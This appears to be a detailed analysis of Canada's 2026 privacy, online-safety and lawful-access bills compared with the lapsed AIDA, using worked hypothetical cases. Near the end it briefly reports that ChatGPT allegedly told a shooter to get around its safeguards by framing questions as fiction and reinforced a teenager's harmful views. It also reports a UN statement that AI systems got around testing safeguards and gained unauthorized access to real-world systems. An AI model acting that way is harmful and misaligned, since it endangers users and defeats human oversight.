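In the summer, the Parliament of Canada's page *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* listed C-36 at second reading, with no debate. The bill does not appear to have moved since then, and by 5 December there was no sign that MPs had voted on it or sent it to committee.

Even if the bill passed quickly, it would take effect slowly. Geist (2026), in *New Rights, New Powers, Long Delays*, sets out seven steps that he expects to delay any substantive reform until 2030 or later:

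1. Parliament passes C-34, without which C-36's new regime cannot start.
2. The cabinet formally establishes the Commission. It has no deadline for doing so, and the new body begins without members, staff or money.
3. The cabinet appoints members and arranges funding, while the Commission hires staff and starts on its 31 powers to make online safety regulations. Officials expect this to take 12 to 18 months.
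4. The cabinet brings Part 3 of C-36 into force, which adds privacy to the Commission's mandate.
5. The cabinet brings the new privacy act into force and, by a separate decision, repeals PIPEDA's privacy rules. The Privacy Commissioner loses his authority over companies at this point.
6. The cabinet designates the new commissioner, and the Commission forms the Division.
7. The government writes the regulations on which some of the new rights depend, such as the right to move personal data from one company to another.

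The 2030 date is Geist's forecast and does not appear in the bill. The cabinet could issue several of these orders within weeks of each other. By Geist's account, Part 3 requires only that the Commission exist, so the cabinet would not have to wait for every online safety regulation. Section 63 would not have to wait for the data mobility regulations either. If C-34 became law in mid-2027 and the Commission took 18 months to set up, the privacy act could conceivably start in 2029.

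But governments seldom move as fast as the law allows. Hurrying would also be risky because, as Geist points out, the cabinet could put the act into force before anyone was in place to enforce it. His broader complaint, which is hard to answer, is that the government could have given the new powers to the existing Privacy Commissioner, who already has an office, staff and 25 years of case history. Geist thinks the reform could then have taken effect in 2027.

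### Bill C-22

While C-36 has waited, the government has pushed hard for Bill C-22, the lawful access bill. C-22 would let police compel a company to identify a subscriber if they had "reasonable grounds to suspect" an offence, a lower standard than before, and would let the government require service providers to retain metadata. According to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026), C-22 went through its committee study, report stage and third reading in the House on 18 June, with 30 minutes for the clause-by-clause review. C-36, the privacy bill that Parliament Audit presents as a counterweight to C-22, had been introduced three days earlier.

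Geist has argued since the launch of AI for All that C-22 undercuts the government's promises on privacy. The conflict is clearest in how long companies keep data. Privacy law requires a small email provider to discard records it no longer needs, while C-22 could force it to keep them, and even to collect records it has no use for. Officials told senators that limiting retention to metadata that providers already collect would undermine a key goal of the bill (Geist, 2026, *Doubling Down on Metadata*). They gave the example of signals between phones and cell towers, which can show where someone has been.

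C-36 would not prevent any of this. It would keep PIPEDA's provisions that let companies give personal information to government institutions without consent in certain circumstances.

The government can fairly reply that C-36 is about what companies do with data for their own benefit, while C-22 is about investigating crime. A country can reasonably want both stricter rules on advertising and faster police access to evidence. But ministers have responded less patiently to the criticism. Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* reports that the government cut off debate as opposition parties tried to address the privacy concerns.

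The timing weakens the government's position. If C-22 takes effect years before C-36, companies will hold more metadata while PIPEDA still governs how they protect it, and the Privacy Commissioner will be unable to fine a provider whose poor security exposes it.

Dufresne has been more critical of C-22 than of C-36. Bronskill (2026) reports in *Privacy commissioner calls for new curbs on government’s ‘lawful access’ bill* that Dufresne asked for limits on the information police could get through a new production order. Nichols (2026) reports in *Privacy commissioner says Bill C-22 must change to protect Canadians* that he also wanted C-22 to include principles of necessity and proportionality.

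The Senate committee granted part of that request. It voted 10 to 2, over the objection of the bill's sponsor, to require the cabinet and the public safety minister to be satisfied that each obligation they impose on providers is necessary and proportionate. It also added an annual report on police use of subscriber information orders. But it rejected a limit on metadata retention, and a motion to reconsider failed on a 6–6 tie.

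On 3 December, before passing the bill, the full Senate voted 49 to 13 against a further amendment that would have stopped the government from forcing providers to weaken encryption. Geist reports that one senator argued that the amendment would erode the bill, but also that it was unnecessary because the bill does not affect end-to-end encryption. The messaging service Signal has told both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its security.

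C-22 is back in the House. The government supported eight of the committee's 11 amendments but opposed the requirement of necessity and proportionality, so MPs may remove it.

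## What was dropped, narrowed, kept and added

Bill C-36 contains no successor to AIDA. The law firm WeirFoulds describes AI regulation as "effectively unbundled" from the privacy bill and lists the parts of AIDA that C-36 lacks: risk assessments, bias mitigation, public reporting, ministerial orders and AI-specific offences. The list is accurate for C-36, but C-34 would apply versions of several of these duties to chatbots, so a fair comparison has to include both bills.

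The table compares AIDA with C-34's chatbot provisions and C-36. It uses Charland and colleagues' summary of AIDA and includes the changes that the Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada motions of November 2023 would have made. The last column gives the combined result of the two 2026 bills. "Dropped" means that neither bill has a real equivalent, and "narrowed" means that the equivalent covers fewer systems or fewer risks. AIDA never took effect, so the dropped duties were only ever proposals.

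| Element | AIDA, June 2022 | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | Bill C-34 (chatbots) | Bill C-36 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-impact systems, for regulations to define | Seven classes of high-impact use, plus general-purpose systems | Public chatbots with enough users | Any commercial use of personal information, with extra rules for significant automated decisions | Narrowed |
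| Risk assessment | Harm and biased output | The same, before release and for foreseeable uses | Harmful content and behaviour | Privacy risks, in certain cases | Narrowed |
| Mitigation | Measures against harm and bias | The same, with tests and human oversight | "Adequate" measures, and interruption in a crisis | Measures against privacy risks, in certain cases | Narrowed |
| Bias | Duty to reduce it | The same, extended to model developers | None | None directly | Dropped |
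| Monitoring and records | Monitor safeguards, keep general records | Also a written accountability framework | Keep all records needed to check compliance | Record purposes, maintain a privacy management program | Narrowed |
| Public description | From suppliers and operators | From operators, and from suppliers of general-purpose systems | Digital safety plan and user guidelines | General account of automated decisions | Narrowed |
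| Incident reporting | Material harm, to the minister | Serious harm and failing safeguards, to the commissioner | None for individual incidents | Data breaches only | Dropped |
| General-purpose models | No special rules | Tests and outside assessment before release | Only when part of a public chatbot | Only when they involve personal information | Made voluntary |
| Stop orders | For a serious risk of imminent harm | Extended to general-purpose systems | Compliance orders | Compliance orders, and interim orders in urgent cases | Narrowed |
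| Regulator | Minister, with an optional commissioner | Minister and a stronger commissioner in the same ministry | Separate Commission | The same Commission, with a privacy commissioner | New |
| Criminal offences | Neglect of duties, plus three serious AI crimes that carry prison terms | The same | Defying orders, obstruction, false statements | Hiding data breaches, re-identifying people, defying orders | Dropped for AI |
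| Maximum fines | $25 million or 5% of revenue | The same | $20 million or 5% | $25 million or 5% | Kept |
| Rights of the person affected | None | To know when they are talking to AI | To flag problems and write to the Commission | Explanation, review, deletion, a right to sue | New |
| Children | No specific duties | No specific duties | Design features set by regulation | All their data counts as sensitive | New |

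### Marks that need explaining

In 2023 the government called equality and freedom from discrimination the "cornerstone" of AIDA, but neither 2026 bill requires a company to check whether its AI treats one group worse than another. C-36 may make checking a little harder, because a company usually needs data on its customers' ethnicity to find out whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group, and C-36 classifies that data as sensitive. Companies could still collect it with express consent, but a cautious legal department might prefer not to have it.

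Neither C-34 nor C-36 includes the kind of incident reporting that AIDA proposed. C-34 requires operators to count user complaints in their safety plans, and C-36 requires companies to report data breaches. Under AIDA's 2023 text, an operator that found its safeguards against serious harm failing would have had to shut the system down and report to the commissioner. Under C-34, a chatbot company that made the same discovery would have to fix its safeguards, since they would no longer be adequate, but could wait until its next safety plan to mention the problem.

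It is slightly generous to describe the rules for general-purpose models as "made voluntary". The 2023 code of conduct includes many of the same measures, including outside audits, and AI for All adds a voluntary certificate. But the government wrote the code to apply until AIDA took effect, and AIDA has lapsed.

AIDA would have let the minister stop a high-impact system because it was dangerous, even if its operator had broken no rule, whereas a compliance order requires a breach. If a chatbot turned out to be dangerous in a way that nobody had foreseen, the Commission would first have to show that the operator's measures were inadequate or that it had broken some other duty. That should often be possible, because "adequate" is a flexible word, but the company could dispute it while people continued to use the chatbot. Under C-36, according to Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer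 Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), the privacy commissioner could issue interim orders in urgent cases, which would help if the danger came from a misuse of personal data.

This element is marked as dropped because neither bill replaces AIDA's crime of recklessly releasing an AI system that goes on to cause serious harm. Both bills contain criminal offences, but these mostly punish companies for defying or misleading the regulator, or for mishandling data.

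The maximum fines are almost unchanged, but many would be much easier to impose. AIDA's fines for neglecting a duty required a prosecution, whereas under both 2026 bills the regulator could impose penalties of the same size itself. The bills are therefore probably a greater threat than AIDA to the companies and conduct they cover.

C-36 also reuses some of AIDA's oversight mechanisms for a different purpose. The 2023 amendments would have let the AI commissioner demand a company's accountability framework and recommend changes to it. C-36 gives the Commission almost the same power over a company's privacy management program, as Gowling WLG's side-by-side text shows. The program covers how the company protects data, handles complaints and trains its staff, but it need not cover whether the company's AI works.

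### A résumé-screening tool that rejects one ethnic group more often

Suppose that the Toronto firm's software recommends 30 of every 100 applicants to a retail chain, but only 15 of every 100 from one ethnic group, although their qualifications are similar. (The figures in these cases are invented.)

Under AIDA as introduced, both the firm and the chain would have had to look for this disparity and reduce it before anyone complained, assuming that the regulations made hiring software high-impact. If the bias was likely to cause material harm, they would also have had to notify the minister, who could have ordered an audit and then specific corrections. Prosecutors could have sought a fine if either company had neglected its duties. AIDA would not have given the applicants an explanation, a way to contest the result or a right to sue.

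The 2023 amendments put hiring on the list, so that point would not have had to wait for regulations. The firm would have had to test its safeguards before the first sale, and the chain would have had to assign people to oversee the software and run its own tests. The commissioner could also have tested the software directly during an audit, which suits this case well because the gap between 15 and 30 is visible only across many applications. But a lost job would probably not have counted as "serious harm", so neither company would have had to report the bias.

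C-34 does not apply to the software, and C-36 does not apply to the chain's hiring, because the chain is not a federally regulated employer.

If a bank used the same software, a rejected applicant would have C-36's rights to an explanation and a review, but only after the rejection and only for her own case. In HR Reporter, a practitioner named Jarvie advises federally regulated employers to give candidates their own privacy policy and get their consent to it. This is sensible for the employer, but consent does not make the software fairer, and someone who needs the job is unlikely to refuse.

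Section 12 might give the regulator a stronger tool, since the current Privacy Commissioner already treats discriminatory profiling as an inappropriate purpose. Osler notes that a breach of section 12 could now lead to an administrative penalty, which was not the case under the CPPA. The Commission could therefore penalise the bank for discrimination by its software. But it would first have to discover the discrimination, and C-36 would not require the bank to look for it.

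C-36 would exempt the Toronto firm from most obligations, other than those on security and data breaches, as long as it only processed résumés on its customers' behalf. If the firm also used the résumés for its own purposes, such as training the next version of its software, it would lose the exemption for that use. C-36 might therefore regulate the firm's use of applicants' data to build the product, but not the retail chain's use of the product to reject applicants.

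### A general-purpose model sold to businesses by API

An American developer sells Canadian businesses access to a large model through an API. An insurer uses the model to read claims and recommend payments, and a bookshop uses it to run a chatbot on its website.

It is hard to say what the developer would have owed under the 2022 text. The government had written that a model alone was not a complete AI system, but it was discussing open-source models that anyone could download. A paid service with safeguards and technical support looks more like a complete system. Even if the service was a system, only regulations could have made it high-impact. The insurer's obligations would also have been unclear until the cabinet decided whether claims software counted as high-impact.

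The 2023 amendments covered the developer in the most detail. Before the first release, it would have had to assess foreseeable uses, reduce the risks, test its safeguards and have a qualified outsider check its compliance. It would also have had to give customers a plain-language description of the model's abilities and limits, but would not have had to publish the description if it sold only to businesses. The insurer, whose software would affect the services its customers received, would probably have had the duties of a high-impact operator as well. The government expected many developers to avoid the overlap by blocking high-impact uses of their models.

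The amendments also covered updates to general-purpose systems. If a change could create different risks or make the safeguards less effective, the law would have treated the result as a new system, and whoever released it would have had to meet the pre-release requirements again. This would have closed a loophole, but it could have been expensive, because developers now release new versions every few months and a customer that modified and resold a model might have needed an outside assessment too.

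Under the 2026 bills, nobody would have to test the model before release. The developer is probably not a chatbot operator under C-34. The bookshop might be one if its chatbot could sustain a human-like relationship, but its website would almost certainly have too few users.

C-36 places most of the responsibility on the insurer, which decides why and how to use its customers' information. Before sending claims to a server in the United States, the insurer would have to carry out a privacy impact assessment and reduce the risks it found. Its contract would have to secure protection equivalent to what the bill requires of the insurer. The developer would have to keep the data secure and deal with breaches. If it used the claims to train its model, it would also take on the bill's other obligations.

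If the model recommended too small a payment, the customer would ask the insurer for an explanation, and the Commission could penalise the insurer for not giving one. The insurer would have to identify the main factors behind the recommendation, but it may not know them because it cannot inspect the model. Large businesses that buy models could use this duty to press developers for better documentation, and so indirectly get something like AIDA's model card. Small businesses would have much less bargaining power.

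### A shopping app that sets personal prices

Amira's online grocer charged her $106.25 for a basket that normally costs $100, because its software inferred that she would pay more.

AIDA defined harm to include economic loss to an individual, so her extra $6.25 was arguably a harm. But the grocer would have had to reduce the risk of such losses only if its software was high-impact, and in 2022 nobody could know whether it would be. The 2023 list covered decisions on the cost of services but not of goods. An app that sells and delivers groceries would therefore have had these duties when it set a personal delivery fee, but not when it set a personal price for baby formula.

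The House of Commons text of Bill C-34 allows the cabinet to extend some of the bill's duties to additional online services, but not to websites or apps whose main purpose is to sell, list or advertise goods or services.

C-36 would protect Amira more than the other three texts. The grocer would usually need her consent and would have to satisfy section 12 before setting her price. Afterwards, she could complain to the new privacy commissioner, who could propose an order and a penalty. According to Osler, the factors for setting the penalty would include the company's financial benefit from the breach, which the CPPA did not list. That factor suits personal pricing because a company could still profit from a breach if the penalty were smaller than the extra revenue.

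Amira could also sue once there was a finding against the grocer. Her $6.25 loss is too little to justify a lawsuit on its own, but if the grocer had overcharged 200,000 customers by the same amount, their combined loss would be $1.25 million, enough to interest a lawyer in a class action. All of this depends on someone noticing her price and the Commission deciding that it was inappropriate.

### A companion chatbot used by a 14-year-old

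A 14-year-old girl talks every night to an app that plays a devoted friend. It asks her not to leave, and over several months she stops seeing her friends.

AIDA counted psychological harm as harm, so the 2022 text could have covered the app if regulations had classed it as high-impact. Coverage under the 2023 list is less certain because a system's class depended on its intended use, and friendship was not a listed use. The government's guide to the health care class mentioned mental health and systems that give health advice directly to people over the internet, so an app sold as a therapist would probably have qualified. An identical app sold as entertainment might not have, unless it was versatile enough to count as general-purpose. In either case, if users might have believed the app was a person, the operator would have had to ensure that it promptly told them it was AI. This rule would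 have applied regardless of the number of users. C-34's rule against posing as a human is narrower because it would apply only to regulated chatbots and would require adequate measures against the risk, not a notice in every case.

In most other respects, C-34 is clearly stronger here. It defines a chatbot by what the software can do, so the company could not avoid the rules by changing its marketing. If the app had enough users, the operator would have to take measures in advance against manipulative techniques that may lead a user to withdraw from other people, and build in any features for children that the regulations required. If the girl wrote that she wanted to hurt herself, the app would have to interrupt the conversation and refer her to a human crisis service.

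Her parents could flag the app's behaviour to the company and send a submission to the Commission, which could investigate, order changes and impose a penalty. But the bill's formal complaint process, in which the Commission must assess a complaint and can order a company to remove content, covers only two kinds of sexual content on social media. They would have no right to a decision on a submission about a chatbot, and C-34 does not include a right to sue.

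C-36 would also apply to the app. Everything the girl told it would be sensitive information because of her age, and what it inferred about her loneliness would be personal information too. She could ask the company to delete this information. Her parents could use her rights on her behalf, unless she was able and wanted to use them herself. Without this exception, a parent might be able to demand a transcript of everything a teenager had confided. If the operator had misused her data and the Commission had found a breach, she could sue for the resulting injury, but she could not sue under C-36 merely because the app had isolated her.

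### From risky systems to personal data and types of service

DLA Piper describes the change in method as a move from standalone AI regulation to targeted legislation. Under AIDA, a company's duties would have depended first on its AI system's purpose and potential for harm. Under C-36 they would depend first on whether the company handles personal information, and under C-34 on what type of service it runs. WeirFoulds' word "unbundled" fits C-36, the privacy bill, but C-34 keeps more of AIDA's approach than its title suggests, in effect applying it to one kind of AI product. A chatbot operator would have to assess risks, reduce them, measure whether its safeguards work and publish an account of them, much as AIDA would have required for high-impact systems.

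The seven classes from 2023 show what became of the rest:

| 2023 class | Main coverage in the 2026 bills |
|---|---|
| Employment | C-36, at federally regulated employers only |
| Access to services, and their cost | C-36, through the rules on automated decisions and appropriate purposes |
| Biometrics | C-36, as sensitive information if it can identify someone |
| Content moderation and ranking | C-34, for large social media services but not search engines |
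| Health care and emergency services | C-36 for data held by private companies, C-34 for chatbots that pose as doctors |
| Courts and administrative bodies | Almost none |
| Police | Almost none |

The bottom two rows show the largest gap. Under the 2023 text, a company selling facial recognition to the police would have had to test its system for bias. Under C-36, the company would need a lawful basis for any faces it collected for its own commercial database. But if its data was lawful, neither of the new bills would require it to show that the software recognised Black and white suspects equally well.

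A method based on personal data also misses harm that has little to do with how a company handled the data. The Toronto firm could obtain every résumé lawfully, store it securely, use it only for the stated purpose, and still sell biased software. A hospital scheduling program could likewise make dangerous mistakes with accurate records. Privacy law has some rules on accuracy and fairness, but it mainly covers whether a company should have the information and what it may do with it, while AIDA focused mainly on whether the system worked safely.

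Another gap concerns AI systems that use no personal information. A system that controls a power station or designs a bridge, for example, could still injure many people. AIDA's amended definition would have included such systems, but none of its seven classes clearly did, so the cabinet would have had to add a class. Under the 2026 approach, covering them would take a new act or a change to the law on power stations or bridges.

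C-36 covers more than AIDA in other ways. Its basic rules have no high-impact threshold, so the grocer could not escape section 12 by arguing that its system was not high-impact. It applies to scorecards and spreadsheet formulas as well as neural networks. This makes enforcement easier because companies and regulators need not argue about whether a product is AI, and it covers crude formulas that can treat people just as badly as a sophisticated model. C-36 also gives people rights of their own, which a loan applicant could use without waiting for an official to act, whereas AIDA was almost entirely a matter between companies and the government.

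C-34 covers some harms that AIDA's definition excluded. AIDA counted only harm to individuals, so AI-generated hatred against an ethnic group might not have qualified unless it injured a particular person. C-34 requires chatbot operators to reduce the risk of such content whether or not anyone identifies a victim. It also specifies the crisis response and the forbidden types of behaviour, whereas AIDA would have left operators to work out which safeguards were reasonable.

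One advantage of the new method is that MPs can understand a narrow bill more easily. The disagreement over a privacy tribunal in C-27 also showed the risk of combining unrelated subjects in one bill, and Gowling WLG writes that stakeholders had encouraged separating privacy from AI. Specific rules can also be stronger, as the companion chatbot rules show. The drawback is that each new type of risk needs its own bill, and somebody has to notice the risk first. AIDA's schedule would have let the cabinet respond to a new use of AI by adding a class, which is faster but gives MPs less control. C-34 has some of this flexibility for chatbots, because regulations can add new types of harmful behaviour, but they could not extend the chatbot rules to hiring software.

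### Rules that nobody has written

AIDA's duties look extensive in the table because they are general, but their actual strength depended on regulations that no government ever wrote. The 2023 amendments settled which systems were high-impact, but they repeatedly required companies to act "in accordance with the regulations". The Toronto firm would have had to assess the effects of its software before selling it, but nobody can say whether that would have meant a two-page checklist or six months of testing.

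C-34 has much the same problem, because although its chatbot duties are more detailed than AIDA's, the cabinet has yet to set the minimum number of users for them to apply. If it chose one million, a companion app with 50,000 teenage users would be exempt unless the cabinet named it individually. In this respect, C-34 is closer to the 2022 version of AIDA than to the amended one, which listed what it covered.

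C-36 depends less on regulations than the other texts do. Sections 12 and 63 would apply as soon as they came into force, so companies could begin preparing now. But regulations would set the requirements for the privacy impact assessments that companies must do before relying on a legitimate interest, and could add to the activities that need no consent. Cabinet could therefore weaken the bill considerably through regulations, without amending it.

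Some marks in the table are therefore firmer than others. The loss of a general duty to look for bias is clear from the texts, because no regulation under C-34 or C-36 could restore it for the retail chain's hiring software. It is much less certain that chatbot users would be safer under C-34 than under the amended AIDA, since that depends on user thresholds, design features and standards of adequacy that the cabinet and the Commission have not yet set. MPs may also change the chatbot provisions when the heritage committee takes up amendments in the new year.

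## The debate since mid-2026 over whether a general AI law is needed

By 5 December 2026 the government had not announced a general AI bill, and there was no sign of one from the opposition parties. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, disputes that AI is unregulated. "You can't develop an AI medical device and just release it," he told reporters in Vancouver on 10 November (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). He is right that some law already applies. How much a general act would add depends on what that law requires and who must comply with it.

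### Six sets of rules that already exist

| Rule | In force from | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal and provincial human rights laws | Long before AIDA | Employers, landlords and service providers | Do not discriminate, even unintentionally |
| Medical Devices Regulations | 1998 | Makers and sellers of medical devices | Get a licence before sale, except for the lowest-risk devices |
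| Federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making | April 2019 | Federal departments | Publish an impact assessment, test for bias, give notice and explanations |
| Quebec's private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | September 2023 | Businesses in Quebec | Give notice, an explanation and human review of fully automated decisions |
| Ontario's Employment Standards Act | January 2026 | Employers with at least 25 employees | Disclose in public job advertisements that AI screens, assesses or selects applicants |
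| Guideline E-23, from the federal bank regulator | May 2027 | Banks, insurers and other federal financial institutions | List, test and monitor the models they use |

If the Toronto firm's résumé-screening software marks down an applicant to the Ontario retail chain because of her ethnic group, the job advertisement should have stated that the chain uses AI. That is more than AIDA would have given her. But the advertisement doesn't have to explain how the software works, and nobody has to test the software.

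She could also file a human rights complaint, normally within a year. Canadian courts have accepted since 1985 that discrimination does not require intent, so the chain could not defend itself by saying it never asked the software to consider ethnicity. She would have to show that her ethnicity was a factor in the rejection, and the chain would then have to justify its method. Showing this would be hard because she knows about only one rejection, and the evidence is in the pattern across hundreds of applicants. Ontario's Human Rights Commission can open its own inquiry, but it would need some reason to suspect this chain.

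Awards under the federal human rights act are also small. A victim can receive lost wages, up to $20,000 for pain and suffering, and up to $20,000 more if the discrimination was wilful or reckless. AIDA would have allowed fines of up to $10 million or 3% of revenue for failing to look for bias.

The same applicant would have stronger rights in Montreal. Quebec's act covers ordinary employers, which Bill C-36 would not, and it lets people learn the main factors behind a decision and present their case to an employee who can review the decision. But these rights apply only when the decision is fully automated. If a manager glances at the ranking before approving it, the chain can argue that a human decided. C-36 would avoid this problem by covering software that only assists a decision.

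Guideline E-23 would make Amira's bank test its loan software before using it and keep checking it afterwards, even if the bank bought the software from someone else. This is close to what AIDA would have required. But the regulator is mainly concerned with the soundness of banks, and a model that turns away reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood may be unfair without endangering the bank.

The medical device rules come closest to AIDA as a whole. Manufacturers need a licence for all but the simplest devices and must report incidents that caused, or could have caused, death or serious injury. Health Canada, the federal health department, can suspend a licence. But Solomon's example doesn't fill a gap that AIDA left, because the 2023 amendments had excluded medical devices from the health care class. His example is good evidence that a sector law can regulate AI well, though the device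 rules don't cover health software that doesn't count as a device.

For federal departments, an existing directive goes further than AIDA, which exempted them. A department must score each system on a public questionnaire, and higher scores bring more requirements. At the top two of four levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive excludes national security systems, and because it is an internal policy, the government can rewrite it without Parliament.

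### What none of the six requires

None of these rules requires a company that develops a general-purpose model to assess the model before release, have an outsider check it, describe its limits to customers or report a serious incident. The 2023 amendments to AIDA would have required all four. The company has duties under these rules only if it takes on another role, such as selling the model as a medical device or employing people.

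Customers may put some pressure on developers to document their models. A bank that has to validate a purchased model under Guideline E-23 will want documents from the developer, and a large bank can probably get them. A bookshop that builds a website chatbot on the same model will have to accept whatever the developer publishes.

The rules also leave a gap in policing. A person misidentified by facial recognition can challenge the evidence in court or file a discrimination complaint, but no rule in the table requires the supplier to measure the system's error rates for different groups before selling it to a police force.

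### Are targeted laws faster and better for investment?

Solomon argues for narrower laws partly on the grounds of speed, but the record so far is mixed. C-34 passed second reading in under five months, compared with ten for C-27. C-36, which is also narrower than C-27, had apparently not had a second-reading debate almost six months after its introduction. Ontario passed its one-sentence disclosure rule for job advertisements in March 2024 but gave employers until January 2026 to comply. A narrow bill gives MPs less to argue about, but the government's priorities seem to matter more, as its treatment of C-22 shows.

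The other part concerns investment. Some members of Solomon's task force had warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms. Sheldon Fernandez, who used to run the AI company DarwinAI, made a more candid version of this argument in The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026). He disputed the strategy's claim that trust is not a brake on innovation, saying that it sometimes is, because his company had to accept that AI systems are opaque in order to use them at all. A law requiring a full explanation of every output might have ruled out some useful products.

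But he also recalled that only one of his company's dozen clients was Canadian, which he blamed on an extremely risk-averse business climate. Canada had no general AI law in those years, or in the year to mid-2025, when 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services. The prospect of AIDA may have put off some developers, but it is hard to see how an act that never took effect could be the main reason other businesses have not bought AI software.

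Critics respond to the economic argument by saying that regulation builds trust. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute said she trusted the plane that took her to Ottawa because aviation is regulated, not because she understands aircraft. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, made the same comparison with food and nuclear energy, and doubted that voluntary certificates could earn similar trust. The analogy is reasonable for a hospital triage system but weaker for AI in general. Aviation rules cover one industry with one obvious kind of failure, and Canada regulates aircraft through an aviation law rather than a general law on machines.

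Attard-Frost also warned that without a federal law, provinces would write their own rules, making it harder to sell one product across the country. Ontario and Quebec already have such rules, so a national retailer has to put a notice in its Toronto job advertisements and prepare explanations for some applicants in Montreal. A federal act would not have removed either duty, because employment is mostly a provincial matter. AIDA would have added federal rules to the provincial ones, although good federal rules might have persuaded other provinces not to write their own.

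Michael Geist, who opposes a European-style act, argues that Ottawa will never outspend the market on AI, so its most useful contribution is a legal framework that encourages investment and trust. On that view, the government's strategy has the wrong priorities because it includes $2.3 billion in spending but few legal details.

### The people on the receiving end

Maroussia Lévesque, a former foreign ministry analyst who is completing a doctorate in AI governance at Harvard Law School, told The Walrus that Canada "took the wrong lesson" from AIDA's failure. She thinks the government should have consulted properly and then defined comprehensive duties. She said the strategy instead leaves "people on the receiving end of AI systems unprotected".

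She spoke before the two bills appeared, and "unprotected" is too strong given human rights law. But her more detailed demands hold up better. She wanted people to be able to understand and contest decisions made with AI, and she wanted clear rules on which company in the supply chain is responsible for what.

AIDA would have met only the second demand, and only after the 2023 amendments. C-36 and Quebec's act meet the first, within their limits. Reviving AIDA would help the résumé applicant by requiring someone to test the software, but she would still have no right to ask why it rejected her. A new act could combine the two, but Parliament would struggle to give her rights against a provincially regulated employer, and has a stronger claim to regulate the national trade in the software.

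Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer and senior fellow at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, objected in the same article that the emphasis on transparency and AI literacy makes individuals protect themselves against companies that know far more than they do. Her objection largely holds under the existing rules. Under human rights law, Quebec's act and C-36's rules on automated decisions, somebody usually has to suspect a problem and complain. The medical device rules and Guideline E-23 require companies to look for problems first, but they cover only two sectors. This is probably the best argument for some kind of general duty, and the government made the same argument when it proposed AIDA.

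Khoo also noted that the strategy never uses the term "human rights". The omission is revealing, but human rights laws bind companies whatever a strategy document contains.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association finds "scant constraints on AI" in C-36. It also objects that federal political parties would still escape meaningful privacy law and that the bill doesn't address police reliance on data held by private companies. Both are real gaps, but AIDA would not have closed them. It would have regulated commercial AI and exempted federal institutions, and it contained no privacy rules for parties. These problems call for changes to privacy and policing law, and a general AI act might do little to fix them.

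### Transparency without a general act

Geist's proposed transparency act would make companies disclose where they use AI and which works they used for training. Existing law already requires disclosure of AI use in some cases, such as job advertisements in Ontario and federal decisions. His proposal would extend that requirement to employers outside Ontario and to landlords and lenders, subject to the same constitutional limits. No law in force requires companies to disclose the works they used for training.

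He has also suggested consistent standards and liability for companies that break their own policies. Such liability would be easy to administer, because the regulator could compare what a company promised with what it did, but it might also encourage companies to make vague promises. If OpenAI followed its own policy when it did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in 2025, liability for breaking that policy would have made no difference. Any requirement to report such an account would have to come from the standards, which someone would have to write.

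Geist opposed requiring AI companies to report to the police because he feared it would make them "surveillance arms of the state". C-34 would leave reporting voluntary, which is fairly close to his position.

### Tumbler Ridge and the Criminal Code

The argument changed in September, when the US magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed violence with the shooter and told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies would face "a clear line to accountability".

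On 29 September Prime Minister Mark Carney said that AI safety would be among the issues "addressed in Parliament in this session". CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) noted that he might have meant C-34 or a separate bill. No separate bill had followed by early December, so he probably meant C-34.

The justice minister's office answered Sharma that criminal law is "technology-neutral" and already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agreed that the Criminal Code needs no change. He expects C-34 to make prosecutions easier because it would give AI companies legal duties. Criminal negligence, for example, includes failing to perform a legal duty in a way that shows reckless disregard for other people's lives. At present, a prosecutor would have to find a duty that OpenAI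 owed to the victims. C-34 would create a duty to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages violence.

This would replace part of AIDA's offence of recklessly releasing a system that causes serious harm, but only for chatbots. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the company's conduct fell far below that of a reasonable company and contributed to the deaths, so such cases would be rare.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, also supports C-34. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), he called it important if the government implements the regulations well. He also said such rules would probably have saved many lives, though this is a guess. The article describes a lawsuit by Kristie Carrier, a New Brunswick mother whose daughter died by suicide in July 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT at first told her daughter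 to seek help but later reinforced harmful views. No court has tested the allegations, but if they are accurate, C-34's crisis rule addresses the right problem. Carrier also wants a court to order independent safety audits of OpenAI, which neither 2026 bill would require.

### Duties on the most capable models

People who worry mainly about advanced AI see chatbot conversations as only part of the danger. They want duties on the companies that develop the most capable models, whatever products use those models. California passed such a law in 2025, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state.

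Carney has endorsed something similar internationally. On 22 September, he and the leaders of 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway and South Africa, signed a statement at the United Nations. They warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain capability levels. The same day, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. US opposition is a serious obstacle to such an institution because many of the leading developers are American.

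Canada's own proposal is a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 after the financial crisis and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Solomon told Jäger that countries would use the new board to cooperate on testing, evaluation, incident reporting and the release of models. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that Solomon had already raised the idea of a safety organisation with other ministers by 22 September.

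His tone has become more urgent since then. Asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to the proposed chatbot rules at home and to a $150 million investment in safer AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*). On 3 December he said countries needed to set up a board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

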